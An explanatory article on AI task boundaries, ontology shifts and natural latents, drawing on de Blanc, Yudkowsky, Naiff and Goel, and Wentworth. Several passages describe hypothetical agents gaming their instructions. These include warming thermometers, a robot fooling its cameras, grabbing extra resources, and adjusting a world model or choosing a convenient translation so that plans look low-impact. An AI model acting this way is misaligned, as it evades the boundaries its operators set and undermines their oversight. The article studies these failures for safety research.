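# Anchoring an AI agent's task boundary to concepts that humans and AI share

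## What is a task boundary, and whose concepts is it written in?

In AI safety, a task boundary is a rule that determines which things and places an AI agent may affect while it does its task, and which effects it may have. The agent must leave everything else alone. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, placing orders or controlling machinery. The part of the world inside the boundary is the agent's task domain. A plumber who comes to mend a tap works within a similar boundary, which the customer rarely has to spell out.

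A task boundary written in an agent's own internal concepts can lose its meaning when the agent learns a better model of the world. One proposal is to write the boundary in concepts that any capable model of the same world would arrive at. Humans and the agent would then share those concepts, and the agent would hopefully keep them as it learns more.

### Domesticity and task-directed AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the general aim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name domesticity. A domestic AI has final goals that limit the scope of its own ambitions and activities. Bostrom argued that specifying how a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability) should behave in the world at large would require settling every trade-off in every situation that could arise, whereas it might be feasible to specify how it should behave in one narrow situation. His example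 is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Its goal might combine answering correctly with having no impact on the world beyond what follows from the answers. He expected trouble with the word "impact", because the AI's measure of a large or small impact would have to match the human one. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a post about the same chapter on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, says that the AI must understand a constrained area of impact in the same way its makers do.

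The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on a related idea, an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) uses the example of an order to "just" paint all the cars on Earth pink (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Much of the difficulty is in the word "just". The agent should not paint everything in sight to be sure of covering whatever might count as a car, and it should not build a second AI that paints the cars and then goes on to fill the universe with pink ones. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky added that an agent with limited tasks may need only limited powers. But he argued that a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and about planes, so designers cannot simply set its abilities in the two areas to different strengths.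 If that is right, reducing an agent's abilities will not confine it to cars, and something else has to settle which of the many things it understands belong to the job.

### An agent in a greenhouse

Suppose an operator gives an agent control of one greenhouse's heater, vents and blinds, and access to readings from several thermometers. The operator tells it to keep the air in the greenhouse between 18 and 24 °C and to affect nothing outside it.

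The temperature half of the order does not limit the agent's efforts by itself. An agent that maximizes the probability of staying in range can always raise it a little further, with a spare heater, then a generator, then a second generator in case the first one fails. If the operator asked instead for a 95% chance of staying in range, the agent would have no reason to go on forever. Even so, the easiest plan that reaches 95% might be to divert the hot water from the house next door, which only the other half of the order rules out.

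Nobody could obey that half of the order literally, because heat leaks through the glass and the heater draws power from the street. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review attempts to make such orders precise. They start from Yudkowsky's puzzle in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". They point out that any action rearranges atoms everywhere downstream of it, and that lifting a finger can change the weather enough to alter which children people conceive. When people talk of avoiding side effects, they mean effects that an agent could roughly predict and that somebody would care about. So the order to the greenhouse agent relies on a prediction and on a way of describing the world that picks out the effects that matter.

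### World models, ontologies and latent variables

An agent's world model is whatever inside it lets it predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. The greenhouse agent might use its model to predict that opening the vents on a cold night will lower the thermometer readings by three degrees in ten minutes. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators. It adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, so the greenhouse agent's model could leave out the colour of the tomatoes.

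Some agents have no component labeled a world model, because they learned directly which actions succeed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must still have learned a predictive model of its environment. An algorithm can extract an approximation of that model from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The approximation improves as the agent performs better or its goals grow more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model extracted from them is worse. In both cases the algorithm recovers a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. This function describes the agent's predictions but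 doesn't show which concepts the agent uses to make them.

A world model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. One agent might describe the greenhouse by its air temperature, soil temperature, humidity and sunlight. Another might divide the same space into a thousand cubes and track the heat in each. Both could forecast the thermometers equally well. Models that make exactly the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine and take as the starting point of *Natural Latents*. An operator therefore cannot tell from accurate forecasts alone whether the agent has a concept of "the air of the greenhouse".

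The thermometer readings are observables, quantities that both the operator and the agent can measure and predict. The air temperature is a latent variable, which the agent infers from the readings and uses to predict the next ones. The agent does not observe it directly, since each thermometer is slightly off and sits in a different corner.

Two notions from probability theory describe how a latent variable relates to observables, and a pair of coins is enough to show both. A bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is 50%. If the first flip comes up heads, the probability for the second rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because the first result makes the heads-heavy coin more likely. The flips are not independent.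 Now suppose the person who drew the coin announces which one it is. If it is the heads-heavy coin, the second flip lands heads with probability 90%, whatever the first one did. The two flips are independent given the coin. In symbols, with C for the coin and X₁ and X₂ for the flips:

P(X₁, X₂ | C) = P(X₁ | C) × P(X₂ | C)

You can learn about one flip from the other only by learning about the coin. Similarly, if two thermometers at opposite ends of the greenhouse have independent errors, then once you know the air temperature, one reading doesn't help you guess the other.

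The other notion is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable A it is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where the sum runs over the values A can take. Before any flip, the uncertainty about which coin came out of the bag is 1 bit, the same as for a fair yes-or-no question. H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. After one flip, you can guess the coin with 90% confidence, and H(coin | one flip) is about 0.47 bits. After ten flips, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.003 bits. The order of the two variables matters, since someone who knows the coin still has about 4.7 bits of uncertainty about the ten flips.

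If H(A|B) is zero, B completely determines A, so Wentworth and Lorell use H(A|B) as a measure of error. The smaller it is, the closer A is to being a function of B. A and B can be concepts. If A is the operator's "air temperature" and B is a variable inside the agent, an H(A|B) near zero means that the agent's variable is enough to work out the operator's.

### What "greenhouse", "air" and "outside" refer to

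The order can only have an effect if its words connect with something in the agent's world model, and each word could match several things. "Greenhouse" could mean the glass and the frame, the space they enclose, or the plot of ground on the title deed. These coincide on ordinary days, so experience of ordinary days won't teach the agent to tell them apart. They differ when a storm breaks a pane or the operator builds an extension. "Air" has to mean whatever gas fills the space at the time, because most of the molecules that were there when the operator gave the order leave when the vents open. If the agent's version of the word is tied to the thermometers instead, it can satisfy the order by warming the thermometers. "Outside" is probably the hardest of the three, because it covers places where the agent has no sensors, as well as things like the street's electricity supply, which a cable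 connects to the heater.

Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem with a webcam. If a user holds a picture of a pink car up to the camera and asks for that, the AI receives only a field of pixels, and it could take the goal to be pink cars, more pink pixels, or more pictures from the user. In another of his examples, one user shows the AI strawberries and other objects while a second presses a button for each strawberry. "Strawberries" and "events that make the second user press the button" fit every training case equally well but are very different goals. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the page with a small real case he had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot had positioned a block so that its cameras showed the block in a slot when the block was far away. As Christiano remembered it, the team fixed the fault by adding information about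 the positions of the robot's joints.

One remedy Yudkowsky considers is a conservative concept, one that is fairly simple and includes as few things as possible. Both "all odd numbers" and the more cautious "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 and the counterexamples 4, 14 and 28. A conservative reading of the greenhouse order would keep the task domain as small as the examples allow, which errs on the side of caution. But it would still matter whose concepts we use, because a rule that is simple in one ontology can be long and awkward in another. For example, "inside the greenhouse" would be hard to state in terms of a thousand cubes of heat.

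Christiano preferred not to write the boundary down. He would have the agent learn which steps its user would approve of, and users would reject large side effects. He also separated two hopes one might have for a concept such as "burrito" (another of Yudkowsky's examples). The first is that the AI will extend the concept to new cases as its teachers intended, and he felt "hopeless" about this. The second starts by defining a burrito as whatever some procedure that people can actually run would identify as a burrito, given enough time, and hopes only that the AI makes no mistakes about the procedure's verdicts. In the greenhouse example, the procedure could be the operator's judgement of each plan, which seems sound as long as the operator can follow the plans. A boundary written in shared concepts relies on the first hope, that humans and capable machines would extend at least some concepts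 to new cases in the same way.

### Three ways to write the boundary

A designer can write the boundary as a list of variables in the agent's world model. Naiff and Goel review a proposal of this type, in which designers choose a very large number of features of the world, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates each feature's value after a planned action and its value in a baseline world, for example one in which the agent does nothing. One way to score the plan is by the largest gap it expects to find:

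impact = E[ maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s_b)| ]

Here φᵢ is the i-th feature, s is the state of the world after the action, s_b is the baseline state and E is the average over the agent's uncertainty. For the greenhouse, the list would leave out the temperature of the inside air and include the neighbour's hot water. An advantage of a list is that the agent can check every plan against it using predictions it makes anyway. The hard part is choosing the features, and the physical size of a change is a poor guide to which ones belong on the list. Naiff and Goel relate a thought experiment in which an AI finds that its actions have put the Earth slightly off balance, which will significantly shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

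The boundary can also consist of limits on the agent's inputs and outputs, such as which sensors it reads, which commands it may issue, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The greenhouse agent could be connected only to a heater with a fixed maximum power. The great advantage of such limits is that ordinary software can enforce them without referring to the agent's concepts. But they constrain the agent's commands and not their effects, so a permitted heater setting can still overload the street's power supply on a cold evening.

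Boundaries in current use mix such limits with ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent to keep to an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and when it must ask. It suggests a record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and free text. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000, a 24-hour limit for the bookings and a hotel near Canary Wharf. A program can check the budget and the deadline, but "near Canary Wharf" works only if the assistant and the user mean roughly the same thing by it. The same is true of "clean up my desktop", an instruction that OpenAI says an assistant might misread by deleting all the files.

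The remaining option is to deliberately write the boundary in concepts that humans and the agent share. People could then state and check the boundary in their own terms, and those terms would still refer to the same things after the agent's model of the world had improved. In the greenhouse example, the operator would give the order in their own words, with some assurance that "greenhouse", "air" and "outside" each correspond to something in the agent's ontology and that the agent applies the rule to those things.

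The assurance rests on two claims. The first is that such concepts exist, so a capable agent that models the same world as its operator will arrive at them, or at something from which it can work them out. The mathematics of natural latents bears on this claim. Natural latents are latent variables that one agent can be sure another agent's concepts can express. The second claim is that the boundary stays tied to those concepts while the agent learns. After an ontology shift, which is a change in the concepts its world model uses, an agent could have an excellent concept of the greenhouse and still apply the operator's rule to something else.

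## What happens to a boundary written in the agent's own concepts when they change?

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for what an ontology shift does to an agent's goal. The goal refers to states of the old ontology, or to things in it, so it may have no definite value for the states of the new one. Until the agent settles how to translate the goal, it can't plan to achieve it. De Blanc's example is similar to the greenhouse. An agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Then it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

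A task boundary has the same weakness as a goal, because it also attaches a value (inside or outside) to the things in the agent's model.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define goals purely in terms of sensor readings, which the agent keeps receiving no matter what it believes about the world. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in its environment, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. This approach would be even worse for a boundary, since the greenhouse agent has no sensors outside the greenhouse.

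### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc worked with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, which gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. A single matrix A gives the probability of each reading given the new state. The old model has the matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

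The core of the method is a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's (it has nothing to do with the features φᵢ in the impact formula above). For each new state s, φ gives a probability φ(t|s) for each old state t. With such a map, the old goal U, which assigns a number to each old state, carries over to the new states:

U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t|s) U(t)

The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might correspond to. This is written U∘φ, the notation for applying φ and then U.

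The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in names, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to that. He added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (despite the notation, it need not be an exact inverse), and looked for a pair of maps that would let each model simulate the other, a relation computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict an action's effect in the new model using the old one, the agent translates its current state with φ, applies T₀ˣ and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what T₁ˣ gives directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

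De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares an approximate probability distribution q with a true one p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

It is zero when the two are equal, and infinite when q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p. For two matrices, he added up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps is the one that minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

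The terms with T compare predictions of the next state, and the terms with A compare predictions of the readings. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each A term, which doesn't fit the dimensions of the matrices. The version above follows the paper's text.)

In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which isn't symmetric, and whether an agent using it would change ontologies erratically. The total is symmetric, though, because swapping the models along with their maps only reorders the terms. Another commenter thought the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, said it was too slow for large models and hoped that others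 would do better. Later work also uses maps between ontologies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), for instance, defines a linear translation that turns one set of features exactly into another.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thought the agent should obviously still go to the right end, or, "stretching plausibility a bit", to the cell just before it.

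He searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the result. The search got stuck in several different places. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
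| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old cell a new cell corresponds to. The two ends match, and the middle cell of the new corridor corresponds almost equally to old cells 2 and 3. Only the bottom row matters for the goal. The new cells get the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end.

Single steps show why the middle cell has to split. Suppose φ sent it entirely to old cell 3. Moving right from there leads to old cell 4, which the published φ⁻¹ translates back to new cell 5. In the new model, however, moving right from the middle leads to cell 4. The detour through the old model gives that cell a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to old cell 2 fails in the same way when the agent moves left. With an even split, the detour gives the correct cell a probability of about 0.36 in both directions, which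 is low but keeps the penalty finite.

De Blanc observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. An agent that starts in the middle cell returns to it with a probability of only 0.276, and has a higher probability of landing in each of the neighbouring cells.

### A boundary through the middle of the corridor

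De Blanc considered only goals, so this calculation is not in his paper. Suppose the operator has allowed the agent to affect only the two right-hand cells of the four-cell corridor. Old cells 1 to 4 then have membership 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the task domain. If we map these values through the published φ in the same way as the goal, the five new cells get membership 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 1, so the middle cell is about half inside the task domain.

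The goal survived the change because the agent's sensors pick out the right end in both models. The boundary didn't survive because it lay between old cells 2 and 3, which the sensors couldn't tell apart. In both cells the agent sensed that it was at neither end, and the cells differed only in how many steps away the ends were.

More observation would not push the figure of 0.496 towards 0 or 1, because the agent already knows that it is in the middle cell and that the corridor has five cells. The figure arises because no single old cell behaves like the middle one, and it does not indicate which side the operator would have put that cell on.

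The agent still has to decide whether to enter the middle cell. If it counts a cell as inside whenever the membership is above a half, it stays out, by a margin of 0.004. But both corridors are symmetric, so the mirror image of de Blanc's solution has exactly the same score, and there the middle cell gets 0.503 and the agent goes in. A cautious agent could count everything below 1 as outside and keep to cells 4 and 5. This is safe, but an agent that did it at every change of model could end up with a task domain too small for its task. An agent that maximizes expected value would treat entering the cell as about half a violation. It would enter whenever the gain was worth more than half the penalty, even if the operator meant the boundary as a strict limit.

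The agent could also ask the operator, which is probably the sensible thing to do. But its concept of "the operator" must still be intact after the change, or it needs a way to re-identify that concept in the new model. There are several proposals for doing this.

### Diamonds and carbon atoms

Yudkowsky explored a more drastic failure in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the reference site Arbital. It describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they build it to consider only universes made of classical atoms, in which a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent tries to maximize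 the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain four other type-6 objects.

Then the agent does experiments that reveal nuclei. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep trying to make diamonds. The agent can't represent a hypothesis of that kind. The simplest explanation it can represent is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. So the agent tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Yudkowsky thought it unclear what behaviour this would lead to.

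Giving the agent nuclear hypotheses would not help if its goal were still blind to them. If the goal assigns the same value c to every nuclear universe, the expected value of an action a is

P(nuclear) × c + P(atomic) × E[diamond | a, atomic]

The part with c is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The agent picks its actions only for their effect in universes where carbon atoms are basic objects, even if it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it lives in one.

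The effect on a task boundary would depend on how the designer wrote it. If the greenhouse agent is allowed to affect only certain kinds of thing, and its new model contains none of them, then it may affect nothing and stops working. This is inconvenient but safe. The rule might instead list things to protect, like the billions of features in the proposal that Naiff and Goel review. If every listed feature has the same value in all states of the new model, then every plan has an impact of zero and the agent may do anything.

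A person goes from "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons" without effort. Yudkowsky called this step utility rebinding and wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ is arguably one, though only for models with a handful of states. A formula would also have to settle cases that whoever wrote the goal never thought about. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, and the original goal doesn't contain the answer. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can't answer just by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

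Yudkowsky argued that an agent's concepts would change long before it discovered new physics, which nobody expects a greenhouse agent to do. A realistic agent doesn't model the world atom by atom. It thinks of an aeroplane in terms of wings when it does aerodynamics, and in terms of atoms only when it does chemistry. It will change its concepts whenever it finds a more efficient way to represent something. A greenhouse agent that tracks heat in a thousand cubes might find that a few patterns of air circulation predict the thermometer readings equally well with far less computation. It would have learned no new fact about the greenhouse, yet a boundary written as a list of cubes would no longer refer to anything in its model. How much the concepts of trained networks actually change has to be measured.

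A commenter under the article argued that the problem is an artifact of the toy example, because nobody would sensibly specify a goal by hand in terms of type-6 objects. On this view, an agent that first learned what a "programmer" is from experience and language could relearn it the same way under a new theory of physics. This is a strong objection to the diamond story, and current agents do receive their boundaries largely in ordinary language. It works less well for the corridor, where everything the agent had seen fitted both answers about the middle cell, so relearning the concept from the same experience would leave the question open. The commenter also accepted that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem. Yudkowsky thought that developers had a fair chance of averting the problem of changing concepts in practice, for example if programmers can keep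 up with changes to the agent's representation or if routine changes leave some levels of it intact.

### Splitting, merging and replacement

The effect of an ontology shift on a boundary depends on what happens to the concepts on either side of the line.

A concept can split. Suppose the greenhouse has double glazing, and the agent's old model had one concept for all the air within the outer panes. Its new model distinguishes the air in the room from the air sealed between the panes. Each new concept comes from exactly one old concept, so the old labels carry over without fractions, and both kinds of air count as inside. In entropy notation, H(old label | new concept) is zero. But the operator never had the sealed air in mind, and an agent that drills into the panes to warm it still obeys the boundary as written. The same problem arises with carbon-14.

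When concepts merge, the agent loses the old label. If an open duct connects the greenhouse to the neighbour's shed, the agent may find that a single temperature predicts the readings in both, and drop the distinction. The boundary ran between the two, so the new concept of "the air" covers both sides of it, and H(old label | new concept) is above zero. In the corridor it is about 0.2 bits if all five cells are equally likely, all of it from the middle cell. The agent could keep the old distinction to preserve the boundary, but an agent that chooses its concepts for efficient prediction has no reason to.

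In replacement, the agent swaps its thousand cubes for patterns of circulation. A pattern that draws air in at one vent and pushes it out at another is neither inside nor outside the boundary, and each cube's temperature depends on several patterns at once. In the worst case, an old concept has no counterpart in the new model. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, imagines a medieval machine that fights disease by getting rid of witches. When the machine learns about bacteria, nothing in its new model corresponds to "witch".

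Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that vary widely in difficulty. Changes in the level of detail are easiest when a law connects the two levels, as when physics explains heat by the motion of molecules. They are harder when many different arrangements at the lower level produce the same thing at the higher one. For example, several gene combinations can give a person blue eyes, and an agent that knows only one of them would leave out some blue-eyed people without noticing. The hardest changes are those like the move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. Both theories describe the motion of the planets, but Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in holding that no logical relation connects their concepts. Pärnpuu writes that the agent would then need "some kind of understanding of the theory", but doesn't explain how to build that.

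In other cases the level of detail stays the same and the world around the concepts gets bigger. Pärnpuu varies the corridor example so that the agent sits in the second row of a four-by-four grid and can still move only left or right, and the top row turns out to have a fifth cell. It is then unclear whether the agent's "right end" is the end of its own row or the far cell it can't reach. Another agent learns astronomy and finds that driving one person to work hardly matters on the scale of the universe. A boundary seems easier to extend than a goal, because anything the greenhouse agent discovers beyond its old model can count as outside the boundary until the operator decides otherwise.

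Some concepts also change because people change them. Pärnpuu's example is a medical system that defines humans as purely biological organisms and then has to operate on patients with artificial parts. If the greenhouse operator sells half of the plot, "my greenhouse" may cover less without any change in the glass or the air, and the agent could not detect this by measuring.

### Impact measured with the agent's own model

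Penalizing large effects instead of drawing a boundary can lead to the same difficulties. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent uses its own world model to estimate both the result of an action and the baseline it is compared with. As the model changes, the agent's idea of "low impact" can drift away from the human one. They note that this happens to people too. Someone who loses their religious faith may come to see private blasphemy, which they once considered a grave act, as having almost no impact.

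Naiff and Goel also describe a motive for the agent to cause such a drift. If it can adjust its model so that its plans appear to have little impact, it avoids the penalty without reducing their real effects. Agents can have a similar motive to tamper with their reward signal, but Naiff and Goel think the motive is stronger with world models, because changing the model also helps an agent achieve its goals. In 2023 they found hardly any research on either problem in low-impact agents.

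The corridor example suggests that the agent might not even have to deceive itself. De Blanc's solution and its mirror image fit the two models equally well, but the middle cell is just under half inside the boundary in the first and just over half inside in the second. An agent with something to gain in that cell could choose the mirror image with no change in the accuracy of its predictions.

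## When is one agent's concept guaranteed to be expressible in another's?

After an ontology shift, several translations of an old concept can fit an agent's observations equally well, as they did for the middle cell of the corridor. For other concepts, the observations leave hardly any choice of translation. Since about 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has been trying to work out which concepts these are, and when one agent can be sure that another's concepts can express them.

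### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads many different learners to use the same concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divided it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant to things far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that people think and talk in terms of these summaries. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

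A spinning gear contains more than 10²³ atoms, but you need little more than its shape and speed to predict its effect on the rest of a machine. The jitter of a single atom affects its neighbours for a moment and then disappears in the noise. Any learner with limited memory that is trying to predict the machine therefore has a reason to track the gear's speed and ignore the atoms.

Wentworth's favourite evidence for human-compatibility is that people can learn words at all. A one-megabyte picture is a string of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures. A learner with no prior idea of what "dog" might mean would need labels for practically all of them, because labels on some pictures would not determine how to classify the rest. Children learn the word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings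 before they hear the word.

For this to work, the possible meanings must also be distinct from each other. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claimed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but he doesn't expect two people to have concepts of snow that differ only slightly. This would help in setting a task boundary, because an operator who pointed roughly at the right concept would have picked it out exactly. But the claim is a conjecture, and some readers objected that different cultures, and even different academic fields, divide up the same things differently.

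### From information at a distance to natural latents

Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarizing whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant far away. He first formalized this in the telephone theorem. Let X₀ be the state of the chunk, X₁ the state of its immediate surroundings, X₂ the state of a wider ring around those, and so on, and suppose that each ring affects only the next one. The information a ring carries about X₀ can't increase as the rings get wider, because no ring can restore what an earlier one lost. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each ring passes on nearly all its information about X₀, so some quantity must be the same in all of them, and that quantity is the abstraction.

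Wentworth later found ways to do without the rings. One was to repeatedly redraw a system's variables at random, one at a time, given the current values of the others. Any information about the starting state that survives this must have been in more than one place, just as you can work out the gear's speed from any patch of its metal. Another was to look for the smallest latent variable that makes all the parts of the system independent once its value is known. Natural latents combine the two ideas.

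In 2023 three other AI safety researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, published a long review of this work. They found the hypothesis plausible in many respects and worth studying, but thought the theorems supported less of it than readers might suppose. The telephone theorem applies only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas the concepts people care about are useful at moderate distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. None of the theorems showed that the summaries have few dimensions, which is the core of abstractability. The claims about redundant information had only rough proof sketches, and Wentworth told the reviewers that a proof he had mentioned in 2022, about the form of the probability distributions involved, was wrong. The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend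 on how one divides a system into variables, that the theory does not account for how hard it might be to extract a concept, and that nobody had run a major experiment.

Wentworth agreed with most of this. He conceded that he had claimed too much about low-dimensional summaries because he had relied on intuitions from physics. He had chosen to keep his arguments informal because he expected the right theory to deal with finite systems and approximations, and he didn't yet know what it would look like. Jenner replied that most of the remaining work was in developing that theory, and Wentworth admitted that this had been harder than he expected.

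### Two agents with the same predictions

The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell starts from two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. In the greenhouse, Alice could be the operator and Bob the AI agent. There are two observables, X₁ and X₂, and both models make exactly the same predictions about them:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

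The agents may disagree about everything else they observe. Alice explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains it with Λ_B, which may be very different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that, whatever variable Bob has chosen, Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, so that H(Λ_A|Λ_B) = 0.

The answer involves two conditions, each with an error in bits. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the independence holds exactly:

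e_med ≥ D( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ) )

With two observables, this divergence is the number of bits X₁ still provides about X₂ once Λ is known. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' variables to satisfy the mediation condition, because a good explanation of how two things are connected should account for all of the connection.

A latent variable satisfies redundancy if you can work it out from either observable alone:

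e_red ≥ H(Λ|X₁) and e_red ≥ H(Λ|X₂)

Their example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch that shows the frame. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

The coin from the bag satisfies mediation exactly, but its redundancy error depends on the choice of observables. The error is about 0.47 bits if X₁ and X₂ are single flips and about 0.003 bits if they are batches of ten, so the coin is very nearly a perfect natural latent over the batches.

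### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any latent variable Λ that satisfies mediation determines any other variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy.

To see why, suppose that both conditions hold exactly. Because of redundancy, you can work out Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match. Now suppose that you know Λ. Because of mediation, X₁ then gives you no further information about X₂, so the result from X₁ gives you no information about the result from X₂. But if more than one value of Λ′ were still possible, learning one result would tell you the other. So only one value is possible, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

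With small errors, the conclusion becomes

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ e_med + 2 e_red

The uncertainty about Λ′ that someone has after learning Λ can be split into two parts. The first part would remain even if they also learned X₁, and it is at most e_red because X₁ alone leaves no more than that. The second part is the uncertainty that learning X₁ would remove. X₁ can give information about Λ′ through its connection with X₂, which mediation limits to e_med, or about something in Λ′ that X₂ leaves open, which is again at most e_red. Adding these three limits gives the bound. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams, attaching one copy of Λ′ to each observable and adding e_red to the error for each copy.

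A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it can play either role in the theorem. Every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables. It also determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest variable that each observable reveals. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each variable determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

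Wentworth and Lorell think this gives different learners a reason to converge. A system that must make its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and one that must still work when any single input is lost should tend to track whatever all the inputs reveal. The paper doesn't prove these intuitions about what training favours.

### The translation theorem

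Alice can guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂.

The "if" part follows directly. Bob's variable satisfies mediation by assumption and Alice's satisfies redundancy, so Bob's determines Alice's. Alice can check that her variable satisfies redundancy without examining Bob's internals.

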